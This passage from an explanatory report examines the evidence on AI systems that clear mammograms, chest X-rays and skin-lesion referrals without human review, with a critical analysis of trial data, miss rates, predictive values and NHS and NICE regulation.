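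Topol reports a 17.6% higher detection rate among the 260,739 women screened with AI support than among the 201,079 screened without it. The recall rate was not significantly higher, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings*. The study is useful evidence about AI support because it was large and took place in an everyday setting. But the radiologists' use of the AI determined the groups, so the women or the readers in each group may have differed in ways that affected detection.

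Vara, which funded the decision referral simulation, also supplied the AI for PRAIM. The simulation assumed that no radiologist would read the examinations the AI cleared, whereas PRAIM kept double reading by two radiologists. A low rate of missed cancers in PRAIM could therefore be due as much to the radiologists as to the AI, and it cannot confirm the simulated result.

#### GEMINI

GEMINI shows more clearly what AI adds to double reading, because the AI's result stayed hidden until the ordinary decision was final. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women who attended screening in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Several of the researchers were affiliated with Kheiron Medical, which developed the AI, or with DeepHealth, but the analysis took place in a workspace independent of the supplier.

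Double reading found 106 cancers. The AI flagged another 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. After human review, the service recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. This increased detection by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. As in AITIC, people found the extra cancers by looking again at images the AI had flagged as suspicious, and the gain did not require the AI to clear any cases on its own.

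The workload savings come from simulations. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, which would have cut readings by 37% without losing any of the 106 cancers. The study's main workflow adds the extra review of flagged cases, which reduces the saving to 31% if one person reviews each disputed case and 19% if three do. A human reads every mammogram in all 17 workflows the researchers examined. The results do not show how many cancers the first reader recalled against the AI's opinion, which is the number needed to judge the effect of removing that reader.

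GEMINI also showed practical limits that would apply to clearance. The AI could not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use, and a clearing service would still need human readers for these. The supplier recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but time and governance rules prevented this, so de Vries and colleagues used older thresholds from the same site. The AI recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. Results for interval cancers will be available only after three years of follow-up.

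### Newer software and trials under way

AITIC and MASAI tested software that has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on 117,709 examinations. The area under the curve rose from 0.949 to 0.976 for cancers detected at screening, and from 0.908 to 0.928 with interval cancers included. The newer version should make fewer false clearances at the same clearance rate, once a service has reset its threshold.

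The same version of an AI can clear different shares of examinations in different places. Transpara 1.7 should give each score to about a tenth of examinations, so a limit of 7 should clear 70%, but in Córdoba it cleared 63.6%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of another AI at 12 London screening sites, where the researchers switched to a threshold with higher specificity after the first 3,678 live cases.

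The AITIC researchers consider their result insufficient for AI to clear examinations routinely. Radiology Business quotes them as saying that automated image quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI are necessary before a large share of examinations are left unreviewed by a radiologist.

The largest new trials appear to be testing AI alongside radiologists. Topol lists two that use Transpara: AIMS in Norway, with 140,000 women, and PRISM in the United States, with 400,000. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a UK trial announced in November 2026 is planned to include about 700,000 women at 30 sites. It tests AI as the second reader, so a radiologist will still read each mammogram. BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening* also describes the AI as checking scans alongside radiologists.

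A randomised trial of true clearance would have to be of similar size. If clearance and double reading both led to 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the rate in MASAI's control group, a trial would need about 270,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase. MASAI ruled out an increase of that size with about 53,000 women in each group because its AI group had fewer interval cancers than its control group.

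## Chest radiographs

Readers check a mammogram for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show dozens, including pneumonia, heart failure, a collapsed lung or a tumour. An AI that clears a chest X-ray has to rule out all of them, and even if it rarely misses any one, the misses add up. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a commercial product that detects up to 124 findings.

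Most of these findings also have no definitive test, so researchers usually rely on other radiologists' opinions or the original report. Hospitals mostly X-ray people who already have symptoms, so many of the images are abnormal and there are fewer to clear. Tuberculosis screening is simpler, with one disease to find and a sputum test to confirm it.

### What counts as a normal chest X-ray

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. An X-ray that is normal for an older patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young adult. After an operation, some changes are expected and others need urgent treatment.

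The definition of a normal X-ray affects how many X-rays an AI can clear and how many of its decisions count as false clearances. Clearing an X-ray that shows a healed rib fracture is a mistake under a strict definition but correct under a looser one. Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload* describes a Siemens Healthineers study of more than 14,000 US outpatients, in which about 71% of X-rays had "no actionable findings". In a Danish hospital study that counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no abnormality, 28% were normal.

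A looser definition is closer to what doctors need to know, but someone has to decide in advance which findings never matter. The developer of the product with 124 findings classes 39 of them as unremarkable. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before any service clears chest X-rays, and they want manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

A patient with a normal X-ray may still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan, but an AI given only the image cannot.

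### The Danish study of 2023

Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit designed to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Their study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), used stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, all taken in January 2020. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements, according to AuntMinnie.

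| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |
| Normal X-rays that the AI cleared | 28.0% (120 of 429) | – |

The AI's advantage over the radiologists is smaller than it looks. ChestLink achieved 99.1% sensitivity by clearing only 130 X-rays and deferring the other 91.5%. Deferring 91.5% of X-rays at random would have given a sensitivity of 91.5%, well above the radiologists' 72.3%. The radiologists had to reach a conclusion on every X-ray, and they may have seen some minor abnormalities but not thought them worth reporting.

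The number of abnormal X-rays among the 130 cleared is a better test of clearance. Ten (7.7%) were abnormal, whereas a random sample of 130 would have included about 94. One of the ten was critical by the study's own labels, although Plesner said in a news release that his team could not find a single major mistake.

ChestLink cleared 28% of normal X-rays, but this was only 7.8% of all X-rays, because most of the patients had something wrong with them:

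share of all X-rays correctly cleared = share that are normal × share of normal X-rays that the AI clears

In Denmark, about 28% of the X-rays counted as normal and ChestLink cleared about 28% of those, or 7.8% of all X-rays. In the Siemens study, the AI cleared almost the same share of normal X-rays, 29%, but 71% of the X-rays counted as normal, so it cleared about 21% of the total. The two AI systems were similarly cautious, and the difference in workload came from the patients and the definition of normal. Among the Danish outpatients, ChestLink cleared a larger share of all X-rays, 11.6%.

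Even specialists can confuse the two figures. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* lists 28% as the share of all X-rays cleared in the Danish study, but the counts in the same table give 8.5%, including the ten cleared by mistake. Across the review's 11 studies, the clearance rate ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The highest rate comes from a study of about a million X-rays in India, only 0.3% of which were abnormal. The AI cleared a third of those abnormal X-rays.

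### How serious the AI's mistakes were

Plesner's team then asked whether an AI's misses are worse for patients than a radiologist's. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covered 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, again from January 2020. This time two chest radiologists used a looser definition, labelling an X-ray "unremarkable" if it showed nothing abnormal or only minor findings from a predefined list. They labelled 37.2% of the X-rays unremarkable and the other 1,231 "remarkable".

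In their original reports, the radiologists had called 158 of the remarkable X-rays unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The 72.3% in the earlier study was also based on X-rays from four Danish hospitals in the same month, so the looser definition probably explains much of the difference.

To compare how serious the mistakes were, the researchers set the AI's threshold so that it also missed 158 X-rays. A chest radiologist graded every missed X-ray without knowing whether the AI or the report had missed it. A miss was "critical" if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked the patient's file or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was "clinically significant" if the finding should have led to some action, and "clinically insignificant" if it needed only a mention in the report.

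*AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (RSNA, 2024) reports that when the AI and radiologists had equal numbers of misses, the AI's were more severe on average. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's condition, so what they leave out tends to matter less. An AI with the same sensitivity as a radiologist would therefore do more harm, and would need a stricter threshold to be as safe. This is a problem for proposals that would only require an autonomous AI to match human reporting standards, unless those standards account for severity.

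At sensitivities of 98% and above, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists had in their reports. It could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, depending on the threshold. At 98% sensitivity, it would clear about 385 unremarkable and 25 remarkable X-rays, together 21% of the total. One of the 25 showed a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The original report had sent her for a CT scan, and at 99% sensitivity the AI would have deferred her X-ray to a radiologist. Plesner recommended testing one of the study's thresholds prospectively before hospitals adopt the method widely.

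### The silent trial at five NHS sites

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, report a much larger test, a silent trial. For 12 months they ran a commercial AI, Annalise CXR Enterprise, on live chest X-rays from adults at five NHS hospital sites. As the reference standard, they used software to label each X-ray normal or abnormal based on the radiologist's report.

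The AI classed 12,422 of the 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%. Its negative predictive value was 94%, so about 6% of the X-rays it classed as normal had an abnormal label. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or overlapped with other structures.

The 94% predictive value makes the AI seem much less safe than the 31 misses in 63,083 X-rays do, but both figures describe the same decisions. The AI and the label disagreed on about 750 of the X-rays that the AI called normal. In 412 cases, the label was wrong because software had misread the radiologist's report. If all 412 were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remain. Most of these must have been minor, because the experts judged only 31 to be clinically significant.

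| What counts as a miss | X-rays | Share of all X-rays | Share of X-rays the AI called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal label | about 750 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Any abnormality, without the labelling errors | about 340 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| A clinically significant abnormality | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses out of all 63,083 X-rays, including 50,661 that the AI would have left to radiologists. This rate describes the effect on the whole department. Among the X-rays the AI would have cleared, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the risk to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist reads.

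The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison with human readers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to search 25,104 X-rays for findings that radiologists had left out of their reports. The radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.14%. The AI's rate is about a third of that if we use 0.05%, but nearly twice as high if we use 0.25%. The second comparison is fairer because each rate then covers only X-rays decided by the reader being judged, whether AI or radiologist. It is still rough, because the 35 misses include only findings that an AI flagged, so the radiologists' true rate is probably higher, and because the two studies may have judged relevance differently.

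The radiologist had correctly reported abnormalities in all 31 cases that the AI missed, so using the AI would have replaced those correct reports with false clearances. The count excludes abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The published summary does not give the total number of clinically significant abnormalities in the trial, so readers cannot calculate what share of them the AI would have cleared.

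Clearance would have saved 20 to 27 hours of reading for each clinically significant miss, assuming the three to four minutes per X-ray that a Dutch hospital reports. Storey and colleagues suggest that radiologists could give nearly a fifth of X-rays lower priority, which falls short of full clearance, and they call for more research on clinical use.

### ChestLink in Birmingham

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives results from a 2024 conference talk on the largest UK evaluation of ChestLink, at University Hospital Birmingham. The researchers compared ChestLink's decisions with 82,761 existing reports, which language-processing software had sorted into normal and abnormal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the 37,048 X-rays with normal reports, or about 12% of the total. It also classified as normal 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported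 as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant.

The preprint *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), another evaluation of NHS X-rays, covered patients referred by GPs. It reports that the AI made 36 errors, or 0.77% of all examinations. The AI called only 20% of examinations normal, so the errors made up about 3.9% of those.

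| | X-rays | Called normal by the AI | Of these, abnormal by the human standard | Clinically significant misses | Significant misses per 1,000 called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP referrals | about 4,700 | about 935 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Storey and colleagues | 63,083 | 12,422 | about 750 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Birmingham | 82,761 | about 10,000 | 426 | 15 | 1.5 |

There were no significant misses in the 935 X-rays from GP referrals, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.2 per 1,000, which is above both of the other figures. The difference between Birmingham and the silent trial is hard to interpret because different experts decided what was significant.

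Aditya Kale, the radiologist who leads algorithmic audit in Birmingham, describes a larger version of the evaluation in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on Oxipit's website. His team collected nearly 200,000 X-rays from 2018, of which 140,000 were of the kind ChestLink was designed to read. The AI cleared just under 15,000. Kale puts the reduction in workload at 10.5%, but this counts only the X-rays within ChestLink's scope. The saving was about 7.5% of all the X-rays collected.

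Disagreement with the original reports fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant reviewed the cases, so much of the apparent error again came from the reports and their labels. The 1% is probably the share of X-rays cleared by ChestLink that were abnormal, because the 4% matches AuntMinnie's figure for the cleared group. Kale instead describes it as the share of truly abnormal cases that ChestLink missed. He considered full live use "a step too far at this point" and wanted a silent trial first.

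### How hospitals use ChestLink

Oxipit's ChestLink received its European CE mark in March 2022 and was the first product certified to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. Oxipit estimates that it can handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting. A hospital first runs ChestLink on stored X-rays from its own archive, often several years' worth, to find out what share the AI could clear with high certainty. When the AI is only moderately confident, the X-ray goes to a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging*.

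Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has built ChestLink into its radiologists' worklist. In tests on about 20,000 X-rays, the AI called 15–20% normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. Although ChestLink is certified, a doctor still validates every result, which Oxipit says Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require. The AI therefore helps sort the worklist but doesn't clear X-rays on its own. The hospital is now studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let the AI clear many more X-rays, and pilots are under way to see whether radiographers or physician assistants could check them first.

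UK law is stricter still, according to Nash and colleagues. Its medical radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report, so a hospital cannot legally let AI issue one alone. Data protection law may also give patients the right to refuse a fully automated decision. Kale, who co-wrote the article, and his colleagues want the rules amended once regulators have set safety standards.

Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania may come closest to autonomous clearance with ChestLink. It uses ChestLink for health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, and performs about 110,000 chest examinations a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The AI separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones so that healthy people can go home quickly. According to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, it can report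 40% of healthy patients' X-rays, well above the 28% of normal X-rays in Danish hospitals. These are the company's figures, and they do not include how many cases of disease the AI missed. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, has since bought Oxipit and plans to develop ChestLink further.

The largest prospective test of autonomous sorting took place in Moscow, with other software. According to the review of 11 studies, AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 preventive chest X-rays, and 290 of those it cleared were abnormal, or about 0.9 per 1,000. The city reported that costs fell by 43.7%. Several of the reviewers had also run the Moscow test, and their table shows no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays. That is hard to believe of any AI, and suggests that the researchers assumed every X-ray the AI flagged was abnormal. If so, the test does not reliably measure the AI's specificity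 or how common disease was.

The Moscow researchers propose having two independent AI products analyse every X-ray and settling any disagreement in the patient's favour. They estimate that this would still cut costs by 40.4% and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. Using two products should catch some mistakes that only one makes, but both can miss the same subtle lesion, in which case no radiologist would see the X-ray.

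## Skin lesions in NHS teledermatology

The UK law that requires a human to sign off every X-ray report covers medical radiation, so it does not apply to photographs of the skin. Some NHS hospitals already discharge patients with suspected skin cancer on an AI's decision alone. The AI is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. According to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, use DERM.

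Only 6% of people urgently referred for suspected skin cancer have it, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices. More than 650,000 people in England had such a referral in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the standard 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

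### From referral to discharge

A GP who suspects skin cancer makes an urgent referral. In areas with teledermatology, where dermatologists assess images remotely, the patient then visits a photography hub. Trained staff check that DERM can assess the lesion, ask for consent and photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic (magnifying) lens.

DERM gives each lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma (the most dangerous if missed), squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. The others are intraepidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis, atypical naevus (an unusual mole) and benign. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM assigns the most serious label.

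| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Benign, autonomous use | Discharge from the urgent pathway, with advice on when to seek help again |
| Benign, with a second read | A dermatologist confirms the discharge or passes the case to the trust's own dermatologists |
| Any other label | A trust dermatologist reviews the images and may choose an urgent appointment, a biopsy, a routine clinic, a phone call or discharge |
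| No AI assessment | A dermatologist reviews the photographs or sees the patient in person |

DERM cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, lists exclusions that include lesions on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes, under a nail, or beneath hair, tattoos or scars. DERM also cannot assess open sores, lesions too large for the lens, previously biopsied lesions, rashes or infections. Patients must be at least 18.

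DERM labels each lesion separately, so a patient with one benign and one suspicious lesion still needs a dermatologist. The white paper gives the usual limit per patient as three suspicious lesions in one passage and two in another. People with more lesions, or with a history of skin cancer, may go straight to an in-person appointment. If a patient declines the AI, staff still take the photographs and a dermatologist reviews them.

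### NICE's three-year recommendation

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. The guidance, HTE24, covers adults in teledermatology services. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, trusts may use DERM "with or without healthcare professional review" of lesions the system labels benign. Trusts must monitor its accuracy, and a professional should check its decisions for people with black or brown skin.

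NICE's committee at first recommended only further research. After formal challenges, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which involves weighing likely benefits against risks that a service can manage. The panel changed the recommendation for that reason, without new data on accuracy.

NICE still wants to know how teledermatology with DERM compares with teledermatology alone. The outcomes to compare are accuracy for cancerous and benign lesions, the share of lesions each service can assess, the number of in-person appointments, and how many patients with benign lesions move to a non-urgent pathway. In a later version of the guidance, HTG746, NICE keeps the recommendation but adds biopsies and referrals from primary care to the list, and makes the company responsible for organising the funding.

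Some trusts may not contribute data. NHS England says trusts should collect it with Skin Analytics, but the company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that sites have to take part only if they have agreed to. If only the keenest trusts volunteer, their results may be better than those of a typical service.

### Starting with a second read

NHS England advises trusts to obtain informed consent before DERM analyses any images, and supplies a template form and leaflets. A new site "should consider" starting with a second read, in which a clinician checks the lesions DERM would clear. The site can move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence in implementation practices". NHS England repeated this advice in a toolkit for trusts in December 2025.

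A short period of second reads can reveal poor photographs and lesions that staff should have excluded. It is much less useful for assessing missed cancers, because if one in 200 cleared patients had skin cancer, a group of 500 would include only two or three. The advice sets no minimum number of cases or target for accuracy.

NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 5,000 referrals with 300 cancers, missed cancers would fall from 15 to six. But at two trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. At that rate, if DERM proposed discharging 2,000 of the 5,000 referrals, a trust's dermatologists would have another 800 to 1,000 cases to review, or roughly 90 to 110 for each additional cancer found.

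A second read by the company's dermatologists costs £17. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by omitting it. Omitting it also shifts responsibility because, according to NHS England's white paper, the company's indemnity insurance covers decisions that DERM makes alone, while the trust or the contracted dermatologist is responsible for decisions made by humans.

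### Where 99.8% and 98.9% come from

The white paper reports a negative predictive value of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes this as DERM "outperforming" dermatologists on more than 33,500 patients, but the data covered 33,693 lesions from 29,778 cases. Ten hospital services recorded the data between April 2022 and January 2024. NHS England commissioned the work.

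Both percentages are for melanoma only. Of the 26,944 lesions that DERM labelled as something other than melanoma, 59 were melanomas and the other 99.8% were not. This group is 80% of all the lesions, far more than DERM would clear, because it includes lesions flagged as other cancers or pre-cancers. Patients with those lesions would still have gone to a dermatologist.

DERM had flagged 19 of the 59 melanomas under another label. The other 40 would have been false clearances, or 4.8% of the 835 melanomas in the data. Of these 40, 17 were melanomas in situ, which are confined to the top layer of the skin, and eight were lentigo maligna, another early form. Ten were superficial spreading melanomas, one was nodular and four had no further description. The white paper could not explain why Birmingham supplied about a third of the lesions but 23 of the 40 false clearances. Its counts also imply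 that DERM would have cleared 19 squamous cell carcinomas, but they do not show how many basal cell carcinomas it would have cleared.

The figure for dermatologists is even less reliable. Edge Health found 19 studies of in-person examinations and chose the two in which melanoma was about as common as in DERM's data. These two, an American study from 2010 and a Spanish one from 2008, covered 1,714 lesions in total. Dermatologists missed 13 of the 47 melanomas. Another of the 19 studies had slightly less melanoma (55 of 3,372 lesions, or 1.6%), and its dermatologists missed only four. Adding it would raise the dermatologists' predictive value from 98.9% to 99.6%.

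The larger of the two chosen studies also included only lesions that doctors had biopsied, so even the lesions judged harmless had been worrying enough to remove. DERM's data included many lesions without a biopsy, for which a dermatologist's opinion served as the reference standard. The second reader could see DERM's label when forming that opinion, so anchoring could have hidden some misses. The white paper concludes that DERM is "at least as good as" dermatologists, but the two sets of lesions differ too much for the comparison to establish that.

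The white paper also did not follow patients whom DERM had discharged without a dermatologist's review, because dermatologists were still checking its benign results. It found 24 lesions that patients brought back after a discharge, on average 16 months later, including one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. The data included patients added as late as January 2024, and the white paper appeared that July, so many patients had much less than 16 months to return. Some lesions may also have changed after the first visit.

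In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report newer company data, from December 2023 to November 2025. A benign label from DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. DERM flagged 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas, 98.1% of squamous cell carcinomas and 97.9% of basal cell carcinomas for review. The data include far more cancers than the white paper, but every author works for Skin Analytics and 22.5% of the lesions had no known outcome. Dermatologists again gave every lesion a second read.

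### An example with 5,000 referrals

If a trust receives 5,000 urgent referrals and DERM discharges 40% of them, the number of those 2,000 people who have cancer depends on which predictive value applies to them.

| Source of the figure | Predictive value | Among 2,000 people sent home |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, DERM | 99.8% | 4 melanomas |
| White paper, dermatologists in two studies | 98.9% | 22 melanomas |
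| The same, with the third study added | 99.6% | 8 melanomas |
| Company data, DERM's benign label | 99.5% | 10 skin cancers of any kind |
| Random discharge, if 2.5% have melanoma | 97.5% | 50 melanomas |

The difference between four and 22 would be large, but the comparison assumes that a percentage from all lesions not labelled melanoma also holds for the smaller group DERM clears. The raw counts suggest a number higher than four. If 2.5% of the 5,000 have melanoma, there are 125 cases, and clearing 4.8% of them would send six people home with melanoma. Both calculations assume one lesion per person.

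The figure of 22 is not a forecast of what dermatologists would do. In the larger study, doctors biopsied every lesion, including those they thought harmless, so the biopsies would have revealed the melanomas they missed. The 95% confidence interval alone runs from 10 to 36, and the comparison also assumes that dermatologists would send home the same 2,000 people.

A discharge rate of 40% is also optimistic. If DERM can assess only three-quarters of the lesions, it would have to clear 53% of those to reach that rate. The white paper's proposed safety standard, a predictive value of at least 99% for melanoma, would also protect patients poorly at that rate, because it would allow 20 of the 125 melanomas (16%) to be among the 2,000 discharged.

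### Direct comparisons with dermatologists

In two of the studies NICE reviewed, DERM and dermatologists assessed the same kind of patients. Both studies were by Marsden and colleagues at Skin Analytics.

| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against teledermatology | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
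| DERM-003, against examination in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap in both studies, and NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. This is weaker than evidence of equal performance, which neither study tested. In DERM-005, DERM's interval was 84.7% to 98.1%. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist's diagnosis was the reference standard for lesions without a biopsy.

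Specificity matters more to the case for autonomous clearance. DERM-005 suggests that DERM would send home about as many people without cancer as a teledermatologist would, so it would mainly save the time spent looking at photographs. It would send home far fewer of these people than in-person examination would.

Much of the variation in specificity comes from differences in the benign lesions tested. In McLauchlan and colleagues' data, DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that needed a biopsy to confirm they were benign. A separate company study tested a version called DERM+ on 983 patients, with a biopsy of every lesion, and found almost the same specificity, 24.4%, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). DERM+ recognised 93.7% of the 126 melanomas and missed eight.

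NICE also considered monitoring data from NHS services, in which DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had outcomes suitable for calculating sensitivity.

The Department of Health and Social Care funded Unity Insights and the University of Surrey to study 9,649 patients at four NHS sites. A University of York group assessed the evidence for NICE and published its assessment as *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026). Independent evaluators still depended largely on data from the company and its partner hospitals.

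### Dermatologists' objections

A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole body and may find a melanoma that neither the patient nor the GP had noticed. DERM assesses only the lesions that staff photograph. None of the accuracy figures count a cancer elsewhere on the body as a miss, so they don't measure how much this matters. The experts who raised the point with NICE accepted that dermatologists currently lack the time for full-body checks. Ordinary teledermatology has the same limitation, so the objection applies to autonomous clearance mainly where it replaces in-person appointments.

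The experts also objected that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. A dermatologist might diagnose an inflammatory skin condition and start treatment at the first appointment, while a patient DERM discharges may have to go back to the GP and join the routine waiting list, where the wait averaged 17 weeks in April 2024. Patients might wait longer for treatment, and dermatologists might save little time overall.

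Urgent referrals for harmless lesions already lengthen the routine list, which also contains cancers. According to NHS England's white paper, 23% of melanoma diagnoses in 2018 followed a routine GP referral. If letting the AI clear harmless lesions frees enough appointments, doctors could find these cancers sooner. Whether it frees enough depends on how many discharged patients return through routine referrals, which NICE has asked the company to measure.

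Two of the three hospital services interviewed for the white paper reported fewer biopsies with DERM, although some clinicians had feared that it would label too many low-risk lesions as suspicious and so cause more. Some consultants said the patients they now saw in person had more complex problems. One service said ordinary teledermatology would probably have the same effect.

### Results from autonomous use

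In autumn 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented the first substantial results from autonomous discharge. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that their study covered 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, where DERM-type software with the highest class of device certification discharged patients without a clinician's review. Of those asked, 86% agreed to let the AI decide.

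| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the AI would discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Patients it discharged after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Further patients whom teledermatologists discharged | 24% | 25% |

Refusals probably account for much of the gap between the first two rows. If 14% of eligible patients refused, 37% would fall to about 32%, and 32% to about 28%.

Routine follow-up was less common than with standard teledermatology (12% against 27%), which eases the concern about waiting lists. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional care. Patients were not randomly assigned to the pathways, so differences between the patients may explain part of these gaps.

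Thomas and colleagues estimate a saving of 2,851 clinician hours compared with seeing every patient in person. That is about 20 minutes for each patient in the study, including the many whom a teledermatologist assessed. A hospital that already has teledermatology would save only the time its dermatologists spend reviewing photographs of the 25% to 31% of patients whom the AI discharges.

The researchers describe false negatives as rare and found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". HealthDay doesn't report how many cancers were missed or how long the follow-up lasted, so the result is not yet strong evidence of safety. A grant from the skincare brand La Roche-Posay partly funded the study.

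The next, much larger expansion is due to start in autumn 2026, when all 18 NHS trusts in South East England will begin using DERM, giving another 9 million people access to it. Stanciuc reports the company's forecast that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early, but the figure is 40% elsewhere in the same press release. Both figures are higher than the two hospital sites achieved. The rollout is due to last three years, until about autumn 2029, but NICE's evidence period ends in 2028 and its recommendation may change then.

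## How far retrospective simulations can be trusted

Breast screening has little live experience of autonomous clearance. Apart from AITIC, most of the evidence comes from retrospective simulations.

### How a simulation works

In a retrospective simulation, researchers start with old mammograms, the readers' decisions at the time and the women's later diagnoses. They run the AI on every mammogram and, where its score meets a threshold for clearance, replace the readers' decision with a normal result. They keep the readers' decisions for the rest, then recount the cancers found, recalls and readings. *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (Yala, Schuster and colleagues, 2019) used this basic form of simulation on 26,540 US mammograms.

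Suppose the 100,000 mammograms in the running example are an archive, and the AI clears 59,700 of them.

| What the archive shows | Women | AI clears | Left to readers | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, and readers recalled her | 480 | 24 | 456 | 24 detected cancers lost |
| Cancer, and readers missed it | 120 | 36 | 84 | All 120 still missed |
| No cancer, but readers recalled her | 2,520 | 630 | 1,890 | 630 false alarms avoided |
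| No cancer, and readers gave a normal result | 96,880 | 59,010 | 37,870 | No change |

Sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%, false alarms by 25% and readings by 60%. The 24 lost cancers and the 630 avoided false alarms are counted directly from the records. The other results depend on assumptions, and a false one can make the AI or the readers look better than they would be in practice.

| Assumption | Whom it flatters if it is false |
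|---|---|
| Readers decide deferred cases as they did before | Neither consistently, because readers may improve or get worse |
| Deferred cases take no longer to read than average | The AI, by overstating the time saved |
| The archive includes the cancers that readers missed | The readers, because the AI gets no credit for finding those cancers |
| Women whom readers never recalled are healthy | The readers if the AI can recall women, and both if the AI only clears |
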